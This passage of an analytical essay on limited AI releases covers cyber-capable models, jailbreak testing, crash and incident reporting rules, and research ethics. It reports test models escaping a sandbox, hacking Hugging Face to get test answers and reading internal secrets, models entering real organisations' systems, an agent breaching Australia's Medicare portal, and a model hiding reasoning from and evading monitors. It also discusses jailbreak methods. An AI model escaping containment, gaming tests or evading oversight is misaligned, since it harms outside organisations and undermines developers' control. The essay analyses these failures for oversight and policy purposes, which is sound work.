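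Both benefits depend on having enough time between steps, and critics object that competition sets the pace. A developer that expects a rival to release a similar model may widen access before it has learned much. If it waits, the public may get the same capability from the rival anyway. OpenAI used a version of this reasoning in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), arguing that many models with strong hacking skills would soon be widely available, including some that anyone could download, so defenders should get OpenAI's models early. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would match its restricted model within 6 to 12 months.

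Such a forecast is a good reason to help defenders quickly, but it gives little reason to believe that a model is ready for everyone. Companies sometimes delay a release despite competition. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed a model called Astra after tests showed that its hacking skills could reach the company's highest risk category.

### Mythos Preview and its first partners

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic also published a 244-page description of the model, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was its first such description of a model it was not selling generally. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the first users were 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than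 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model for defence, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits.

By June 2, roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, an average of about 200 each. This was strong evidence of the model's capability, but finding flaws makes software safer only once someone fixes them. Anthropic said that checking, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck. If rivals were to have similar models in 6 to 12 months, defenders would have to fix between 190 and 385 flaws a week to clear the first 10,000 by then, while continuing to find more.

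Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, adding industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. To justify the expansion, the company cited what the first partners had found and the importance of the new partners' software. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. These are good reasons to help the organisations, but they concern the benefits of access. Anthropic did not report how often the first partners had misused the model or lost control of an account, which would have been evidence about the risk.

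### OpenAI's verified defenders

OpenAI gave access to a wider group through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began as a pilot in February 2026. A request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from its owner or from an attacker, so a model that refuses all such requests also obstructs defenders. OpenAI let individuals verify their identity through an automated check and invited some security teams to apply for more permissive models. It continued to monitor automatically for suspicious activity.

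In April OpenAI began extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's much smaller group. OpenAI argued that a company should not decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and that objective checks could admit small organisations as well as large ones. It still limited its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

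OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access that existed by May. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as analysing malware or checking that a fix works. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber for tasks such as authorised attacks on a client's systems. OpenAI had trained this model mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The company hoped feedback from the smaller group would show where it needed tighter checks.

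In August, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber in response to security researchers' complaints that GPT-5.5-Cyber still refused too much of their work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the models on a set of advanced requests, such as requests for ways to bypass a login. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of them and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% with its usual safeguards and only 2% when OpenAI removed the filters around it, because the model itself had learned to refuse.

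These figures measure over-blocking only if the person asking has a legitimate purpose, and someone who steals a defender's account gets the same 95%. OpenAI therefore combines identity checks with monitoring, legal attestations and limits on approved use, and since September 1 it has required individual members to use hardware security keys. These measures matter more as the programme grows. If each account had a one-in-1,000 chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 5% with 50 accounts and over 99% with 5,000.

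### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, a week after it expanded Glasswing, Anthropic released a new model in two versions, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival's. When a classifier detects one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user receives a notice. Mythos 5 lacks the cybersecurity restrictions. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic from both versions for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests.

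Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers too strict, and said the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Some users can be affected much more often than that average. If 10% of sessions concern the restricted subjects and 5% of all sessions trigger a classifier, up to half of the sessions on those subjects lose access to the stronger model. Biologists were affected most, because Anthropic blocked Fable 5 from answering most requests in their field. Within three days of launch, many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad.

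The evidence for the public release came mainly from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. They looked for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour rather than a single kind. An external competition with rewards for success produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. In another test, Fable 5 complied with none of an outside partner's single harmful requests, even when the partner combined them with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief trial.

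By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak are compatible with a rate as high as one per 330 hours of effort. At that rate, 100 attackers working full-time would find about 12 a week. The true figure could be far lower or higher, because hours of hacking are not independent trials. Attackers learn from failures, share what works and may be better than the testers. Anthropic considered it likely that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, and aimed to make the search slow and expensive enough for its monitoring to catch attackers.

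The Glasswing partners' two months of experience contributed little to this evidence. They had shown that the model was dangerous enough to need safeguards, but they could not show that Fable 5's new classifiers would withstand hostile members of the public. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that it had "yet to develop" the highly robust safeguards a general release would require, and on June 9 it judged its safeguards robust enough. The work may have been nearly complete by June 2, since the company had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before launch, but the Glasswing expansion that week cannot have supplied the missing evidence.

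### A bypass and an 18-day suspension

On June 12 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals, including its own non-citizen employees, access to either version (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both versions for everyone. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

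In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It later found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. This is the right comparison for judging the harm from that jailbreak, as the Cornell comparison was for GPT-2, but it does not settle how much more harm another jailbreak could do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the answer, but it reports that government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

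Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on June 26, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says a new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic adds that the few replies that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker.

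It is unclear whether public release helped expose the bypass. Amazon's cloud business was a Glasswing partner, and its researchers are professionals, so a well-chosen group of testers might have found the same technique without a public release. The episode showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can obtain it. The last criterion depends heavily on scale, because one person can publish a technique for millions to use.

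### Access at the end of 2026

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, was the first model to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. In a few days, security teams could find an obvious malfunction but learn very little about how the public would use or misuse the model.

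The case for wide release therefore depended on tests that OpenAI had already done. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra resisted jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour, meaning actions contrary to what its developer intended. But OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. If the flags came from a monitor that reads this reasoning, the number of flags may have fallen partly because the monitor missed some misbehaviour. OpenAI also monitors Astra's tool use after release, which helps to the extent that the monitor still works.

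Both companies now offer a public version with safeguards and more permissive access for people they have vetted. OpenAI calls its two restricted levels Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and describes Daybreak Access as its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

| Access | Who can get it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | The public | A model with safeguards that block or limit risky work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology |
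| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists | The same model with advanced abilities for approved work |
| OpenAI's general models | The public, with the newest models limited to some plans | Standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | General models with safeguards adapted to defensive work |
| Daybreak Red | Approved users who do advanced security research or testing | Specialised models that refuse far less |

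Security teams can also apply to use advanced abilities on some of Anthropic's other models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. In June, the company required 30-day retention for all traffic on its Mythos-class models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now lets some cybersecurity customers keep existing agreements that Anthropic will store none of their data, until a new system can monitor data on the customers' own computers. This protects sensitive security work, but it leaves Anthropic with less evidence to review if one of these customers misuses the model or has an account stolen.

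### What vetted users can and cannot find

A few hundred expert users can reveal a lot about a model's capabilities. They know their own software, can tell a real flaw from a false alarm, and will notice when a model refuses legitimate work. OpenAI's more permissive model and the thousands of flaws found through Glasswing both came from this kind of use. Experts can also test a dangerous ability on systems they own before criminals get it.

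Restricted releases are much less likely to reveal misuse, because vetting is meant to keep out the people who would attempt it. Suppose one user in 10,000 is hostile. A random group of 4,000 users would have a 67% chance of including no hostile users, and vetting should raise that chance. Ten million public users would include about 1,000 hostile ones. A clean record in the small group mainly shows that the vetting worked, and is weak evidence of how the safeguards would cope with those 1,000.

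Security professionals also don't represent the people who make ordinary mistakes. An expert may reject a faulty repair that a small business would install, or run an AI agent in isolation where a hobbyist would give it access to everything. Even experts need help limiting an agent's access. OpenAI is urging Daybreak customers to stop giving its coding agent full access and to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them.

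A wider release also reveals different kinds of over-blocking. A penetration tester can tell OpenAI that a model refuses to examine a login system, but will not discover that a classifier mistakes a student's biology homework for weapons research. Mythos 5 users could not test Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers because their version lacked them. Only Fable 5 users could show how often it blocked harmless work, and they did so within days.

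Other effects depend on the number of users. Fifty organisations were enough to create a backlog of unpatched flaws. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need similar tools. If many of them scan the same free software, its volunteer maintainers could receive the same report hundreds of times. A small trial also reveals little about how attackers will adapt once most of their targets have an AI defender.

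### Tests that reached other companies

Restricting who could use a model did not limit its effects to those users. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models escaped the isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They then broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets, to get the test answers.

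The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also entered OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the Hugging Face breach until a week after it happened. Two OpenAI employees later said the agents had set up a message board to share the vulnerabilities they found, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

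Anthropic then searched its records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. A later search brought the total to four. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one model uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository and another attacked a company's website in four runs. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

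Three incidents in 141,006 runs is one per 47,000, while four in 481 million transcripts would be one per 120 million. The first rate is more informative because it counts only runs in which the failure could have occurred. But it is a poor forecast because the incidents had a shared cause. Correcting that one partner's setup might prevent nearly all such incidents, and a similar error elsewhere could produce many more.

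The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on August 4. The Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

Better isolation would address the first two companies' incidents, but it would not have helped in the Institute's test, where internet access was part of the design. Safety in that test depended on the model's restraint and on someone watching closely enough to stop it. All these tests also ran without some of the public versions' safeguards, because the testers wanted to measure the models' full abilities. A single test run can therefore be more dangerous than a single public conversation with the same model. Limiting access to a list of approved users would not have protected the organisations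 whose systems the models entered, which had no part in the tests.

### Whether to keep the strongest models internal

By November, some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to stop releasing the most capable models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to control them in internal tests. Some employees wanted to keep future models for internal use, perhaps selling products built with them instead of access to the models, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which is the competition objection raised from inside the companies.

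Worried people may be more willing to speak to a reporter, so the number of sources does not show how common these views are among staff. The companies did not dismiss the problem. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, but that withholding a model is not enough: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

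The Hugging Face breach supports Anthropic's point, since one of the models involved was never meant for release. Keeping a model internal prevents some harms, because criminals cannot subscribe to it and millions of people cannot come to depend on it. But employees may still use it heavily. If 5,000 of them each gave it 50 tasks a day, a failure that occurs once per million tasks would happen every four days on average. The model might also have access to the company's code, security systems and future models, which an ordinary subscriber would not have.

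Internal use also leaves fewer outsiders able to notice a fault. A developer can partly compensate by inviting independent investigators. After its testing incidents, Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to transcripts from beyond the incident period and let employees share confidential information with it. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, and Anthropic had to consent to any extension.

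## Who learns of failures: incident reports and missing exposure data

The developer of a beta has the logs, complaints and usage figures. Regulators and the public have only what the developer publishes or must report by law, so they may learn very little from a beta even when the developer learns a great deal. NHTSA's Standing General Order on crashes involving automated driving is among the most detailed reporting rules for AI in public use. It gives the regulator early notice of serious crashes, but companies do not have to report the mileage needed to calculate crash rates, and they can withhold much of what happened from the public.

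### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA first issued its crash-reporting order in 2021. It binds only the carmakers, suppliers and robotaxi operators that NHTSA has named, of which there were 106 in May 2026. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. A company must report certain crashes on US public roads if its system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the end of it. It therefore can't leave out a crash on the grounds that the software handed back control just before the impact.

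A company has five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, which include driverless taxis, the same deadline applies if any vehicle needs towing after the crash. Operators of these systems must report most lesser crashes by the 15th of the following month, but they can leave out a crash that causes $1,000 or less in damage if another vehicle hit theirs. Companies don't have to file monthly reports for supervised systems such as Tesla's FSD.

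A company's five days to report a crash start when it receives notice from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. Penalties for late or untruthful reports can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. But a company can't report a crash it never hears about. Some cars automatically send crash data to the manufacturer, while other manufacturers depend on owners to contact them. Even Tesla, whose cars send data, has told NHTSA that it did not consistently identify FSD crashes.

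The 2025 amendment gave companies five days to report the most serious crashes. They previously had one day, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. They also no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash whose only listed consequence was a tow, a change that Consumer Reports criticised. NHTSA estimates that the paperwork has fallen from 31,319 to 19,208 hours a year. The longer deadline probably matters little, since investigations take months. Losing the tow-away reports matters more, because less severe crashes are usually more common than deaths and can show a pattern sooner.

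The order does not cover failures without a crash. NHTSA declined to add near misses because of the extra work for companies (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). The order therefore did not require Waymo to report the times its cars passed stopped school buses in Austin or drove into closed freeway lanes without hitting anything.

### What Tesla keeps from the public

A company can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the crash narrative. NHTSA still receives the full report. It tells companies to mark only the passages that need protection, and it withholds those passages from the public unless its chief counsel rejects the request.

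Tesla files about 85% of all driver-assistance crash reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes so far. Lambert (2026) found in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla withholds three parts of virtually every report, including 99.9% of the narratives. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of theirs.

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes from October 2025. A Model 3 stopped in a live lane of a Florida freeway, and another did the same in Arizona. Other vehicles hit both cars, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's reports confirm that a driver-assistance system was engaged and that the cars were at 0 mph, but the public versions do not explain why the cars had stopped. The software may have braked for a nonexistent obstacle, the driver may have stopped responding, or the car may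 have broken down, and each would need a different remedy. Because the public reports withhold the software version, outsiders also cannot tell whether other crashes involved the same release.

Journalists at the news site Electrek identified the two crashes by matching the city, time, vehicle and road in Tesla's reports with local news coverage. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that by November their investigation had linked three more fatal crashes to Tesla's systems. This method finds only crashes that the press covered in enough detail, so it cannot show how common such stops are.

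Waymo's reports are much fuller. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from June 2026. A Waymo car was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale when a speeding SUV swerved across two lanes and hit it from behind, seriously injuring the SUV's driver. Without the narrative, the report would show only that a driverless car was involved in a serious-injury crash. Still, the account is Waymo's own, and it places Scottsdale in California instead of Arizona. NHTSA has declined to require independent verification, partly because that would delay the reports.

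Tesla now publishes narratives for its robotaxi crashes. Electrek (2026) reported that in May 2026 Tesla refiled all 17 of its earlier robotaxi reports with the narratives unredacted. They showed that remote operators were driving in two of the crashes. One operator drove up a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, and another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Publishing narratives can therefore also protect the software's reputation, because outsiders previously had no way of knowing that a person was driving.

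### The case for confidentiality

The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the withheld information. Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public* reports Tesla's argument that releasing it would let rivals judge how well each software version worked and perhaps count the crashes linked to it. A federal judge largely agreed. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that the judge found the versions and narratives confidential because disclosure would cause competitive harm. The judge was not persuaded that revealing whether cars were in suitable conditions would do any harm.

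Tesla's argument has some force. A rival that could compare crashes across versions might learn which changes worked without paying for the testing. A company that records crashes carefully also has more to disclose than one that doesn't, and bad publicity could give it a reason to record less.

But when a beta changes every few weeks, owners and researchers most need to know whether the new version is worse than the last. Other carmakers publish their crash narratives, and Tesla publishes them for its robotaxis, which suggests that a company can describe a crash without revealing trade secrets. A rival could learn more from thousands of narratives than from a few dozen, so the cases are not identical. Tesla could still withhold the technical passages and publish what the car did, which NHTSA's instructions already provide for.

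Tesla's secrecy extends beyond crash reports. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that NHTSA asked Tesla 21 questions about how the Cybercab meets safety standards, and that the public version of Tesla's reply contains no information. Popa reports that the Dutch regulator, which approved FSD in April 2026, sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. The regulators may know enough to make sound decisions, but outsiders cannot check them.

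### Why crash counts mislead

Tesla reported 207 driver-assistance crashes for May 2026, its highest monthly total so far, according to ArenaEV's *Inside Tesla's redacted record crash surge*. FSD subscriptions grew by 35% between December 2025 and June 2026. If crashes grew in proportion to subscriptions, a monthly total of 154 in December would have risen to about 207 by June with no change in the risk per mile.

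Crash reports are also hard to compare between companies. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a manufacturer with better data from its cars may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them. Suppose two companies' fleets each have 100 reportable crashes over the same distance. If one company detects 90 automatically and the other hears of 20 from owners, the first will look four and a half times as dangerous.

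Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive. When commenters asked for mileage, the agency replied that the order is an early-warning tool, not designed to compare companies. It can ask for mileage during an investigation, as it did in its inquiry into Teslas running red lights. This approach works when a few reports make a fault obvious, but a regulator cannot spot a gradual rise in the crash rate from counts alone.

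Reporting a monthly mileage total would add little work. NHTSA estimates that each crash report takes two hours. If each mileage report took as long, 106 companies would spend about 2,500 hours a year on mileage reports, equal to 13% of the current burden. Splitting the miles by software version and road type would take longer but be far more useful. For now, outsiders mostly depend on rates that the companies calculate themselves. Senator Markey's office (2026) complained to NHTSA in June of "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's safety data, but critics cannot produce a corrected figure without the underlying records.

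### Thirty-nine incidents in 23.4 million miles

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to supply the missing exposure data for autonomous vehicles. They took 75 incidents dated July 2014 to February 2025 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on press reports. For exposure, they used the mileage that companies testing autonomous vehicles report to California's DMV, which totaled 23.4 million miles from December 2020 to November 2024. The database had 39 incidents in that period, or 1.67 per million miles.

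They also estimated how the number and rate of incidents changed over time. The p-value is the chance of seeing a trend at least this steep if there were no underlying trend.

| Measure | Period | Change per month | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | 2014–2025 | +0.006 | 0.775 |
| Number of incidents | Dec 2020–Nov 2024 | −0.007 | not given |
| Incidents per million miles | Dec 2020–Nov 2024 | −0.023 | 0.274 |

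Abraham and colleagues suggest that growing use, not growing risk, explains the number of incidents. This is plausible, but their data don't establish it. Neither the rise in the first row nor the fall in the last row is statistically significant, and the two cover different periods. Over the four years with mileage data, the raw count also fell slightly. The estimated fall in the rate over those years adds up to about 1.1 incidents per million miles. That would be a large improvement, but the data are also compatible with no improvement.

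The incidents also don't all come from the driving counted in the mileage total. The miles were all driven in California, but the incidents come from several places and include near misses. One, from May 2021, concerns allegations that Tesla misrepresented Autopilot and FSD, not a crash. If only 20 of the 39 incidents involved cars whose miles are in the total, the rate would be 0.85 per million miles instead of 1.67.

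The mileage data are also incomplete. Their highest monthly total for all companies in California is 1.05 million miles, yet Waymo's driverless cars averaged about 1.1 million miles a month in San Francisco alone in 2024, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The DMV's test reports probably leave out much of Waymo's commercial service. Missing miles make the crash rate look too high, and if more were missing in later years, they could hide a real improvement. Abraham and colleagues urge caution in comparing their rate with the roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers.

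Press coverage is a poor measure even of changes in the number of crashes. Monthly incident counts based on press reports had a correlation of only 0.12 with the collisions that companies had to report to the DMV. When Cruise suspended its service in October 2023, its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero, but the press-based count rose because the suspension made news. The autonomous-vehicle incidents also reached the database an average of 170 days after they happened.

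Abraham and colleagues conclude that a panel of experts should use such data to judge whether a type of harm is, for example, rare, expanding rapidly or under control. Experts could recognise that Cruise had taken its cars off the road, which a formula based on press reports would miss. But experts also need some measure of use to distinguish a product that is spreading from one that is becoming more dangerous.

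### Reporting duties for frontier models

The rules for frontier AI models cover much rarer events than the crash order. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a capable model that took less computing to train could fall outside it. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law lists four kinds of incident:

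- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

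New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's definitions but shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and applies to large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice adds specific deadlines.

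| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Usage figures required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash order | Specified crashes with the system engaged | 5 days, or monthly for lesser driverless crashes | No |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights law | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | No |

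Without usage figures, a regulator who receives two reports one year and six the next cannot tell whether the models became more dangerous or people used them three times as much. Choosing the right figure is harder for AI models than for cars. The incident rate in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, for example, depended heavily on which runs counted as exposure. A developer free to choose its own figure could pick one that made its record look good, so the rules would have to specify which to use.

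The public will also learn less about these incidents than about Tesla's crashes. Even a redacted crash report includes the city, month and vehicle, but California exempts reports of these incidents from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. Abraham and colleagues recommend broader reporting, with deadlines from 24 hours to 15 days depending on severity, and legal protection for companies that disclose near misses.

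### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The gap was between 63 and 121 days. Part of it may have been detection delay, and the rest was disclosure delay, the time between a developer discovering a failure and reporting it to the people affected or their government.

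Neither state's reporting deadline would normally apply to a breach like this. The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct effects minor. Without deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, it would count as a critical safety incident only if the model had also deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth category describes. New York's law was also not yet in force. If both deadlines had applied and OpenAI had discovered the breach immediately, it would have missed the 15-day deadline by at least 48 days and the 72-hour deadline by at least 60 days.

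The EU's definition comes closer, because unauthorised access to health data could breach fundamental-rights law. Even then, OpenAI would have had to notify EU authorities, not Australian ones. Australia's data-breach law requires the organisation that holds the data to give notice of a breach, but the organisation cannot do so if it has not noticed the breach.

A shorter deadline alone would therefore not have brought the news to Australia sooner. Earlier notice would have required a duty to report unauthorised access even when nobody is hurt, and to tell the owner of the affected system directly. Until someone told them, the portal's operators had little reason to check what the agent had read or whether anyone else had gained access the same way.

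## Can the public be test subjects?

The people who run Australia's Medicare portal never agreed to have an AI agent inside their system, and pedestrians who cross in front of a car running beta driving software haven't agreed to be part of a test. Whether a developer may put such people at risk is a separate question from whether it learns anything by doing so. Even a well-designed test can wrong the people in it, and avoiding that doesn't ensure that the developer learns much.

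### When public use counts as a test

To use a public release as a test, a developer has to state beforehand what it expects, record exposure, compare the results with a baseline, have a way to detect harm, and decide what result would make it stop. Netflix's canary releases meet all these conditions for slow playback. OpenAI's A/B tests of the GPT-4o update compared two versions but did not measure flattery, so they tested whether users liked the update, not whether it was good for them. Tesla has recorded billions of supervised miles, but its drivers choose when to switch the system on, so those miles are not directly comparable with manual driving.

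*Editors' Overview* (2016), which introduces a collection of papers on experiments and technology, describes two philosophers' views of experiments. Hansson distinguishes experiments from non-experimental observations. Kroes argues that the scientific idea of control loses its usual meaning once a technology is part of society. No carmaker can hold the weather, traffic and drivers constant, but it could randomly assign two software versions to similar cars, which would balance those conditions on average.

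In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) uses "experimental" more broadly, for any technology that people have too little experience using to judge its benefits and risks. Introducing such a technology is, in his view, an experiment on society even if no one designed it as one. This describes the position of the people at risk well, since a pedestrian is in the same danger whether or not the carmaker has a research plan. However, a release can be an experiment in this sense without producing useful information.

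Poor design also makes a risk harder to justify. Research ethicists treat sound method as an ethical requirement because people in a badly designed study take risks from which nobody learns. If a developer does not check whether its chatbot flatters users, exposing another million people to flattery does more harm without teaching the developer anything about the problem.

### The rules for research on people

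In the United States, the ethics of research on people rests largely on *The Belmont Report*, which a national commission wrote in 1979 and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes. Among the abuses it cites is the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from poor black men with syphilis in order to watch the disease progress. It sets out three principles:

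- respect for persons, which means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to;
- beneficence, which means doing no harm, and making the benefits as large and the risks as small as possible;
- justice, which means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

Respect for persons normally requires informed consent. Researchers have to give people enough information, make sure they understand it, and leave them free to refuse. The commission suggested that volunteers may need to know more than patients do, because they accept a risk that their own care does not require.

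The Belmont Report does not automatically classify a new or untested procedure as research. A doctor who tries something unusual to help one patient is practising medicine. But the report says that radically new procedures should become the subject of formal research early on, and that any activity that includes any research should have outside review. A developer that calls a release an ordinary product update while studying how users react to it would have trouble meeting that standard.

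The Common Rule turns these principles into regulation, but it applies only to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, according to HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). It does not cover privately funded research by companies, according to *Is the current regulatory framework for direct-to-consumer microbiome-based tests sufficient* (2025), although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules to protect people in the trials that companies run to get medical devices approved. A company therefore needs a review board's permission to try a new heart implant on 100 patients, but generally doesn't need it to try a new chatbot on a million users.

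Besides its funding requirement, the Common Rule's definitions limit what it covers. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", so a test meant only to decide whether to ship one update may not qualify. It defines a human subject as someone about whom a researcher obtains information by interacting with them or intervening in their surroundings, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. A pedestrian whom a test car merely passes probably fits neither description. *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* similarly notes that people whom a research participant's phone happens to record are not human subjects, so a review board may not consider their rights. Extending the Common Rule to every AI developer would still leave out most bystanders.

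A review board can waive consent if the research could not practicably go ahead otherwise, the waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare, and the risk is minimal. Where appropriate, researchers must also inform people afterwards. "Minimal" means no greater than the risks of daily life or routine medical examinations. Daily life includes traffic, so a driving beta could meet this standard if it were no more dangerous than an ordinary car. But the test is meant to find out whether it is more dangerous.

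### Volunteers, unwitting users and bystanders

The Common Rule's standards are still a useful yardstick for companies that don't have to follow them.

| Person | Knows about the test? | Can refuse? | Can leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
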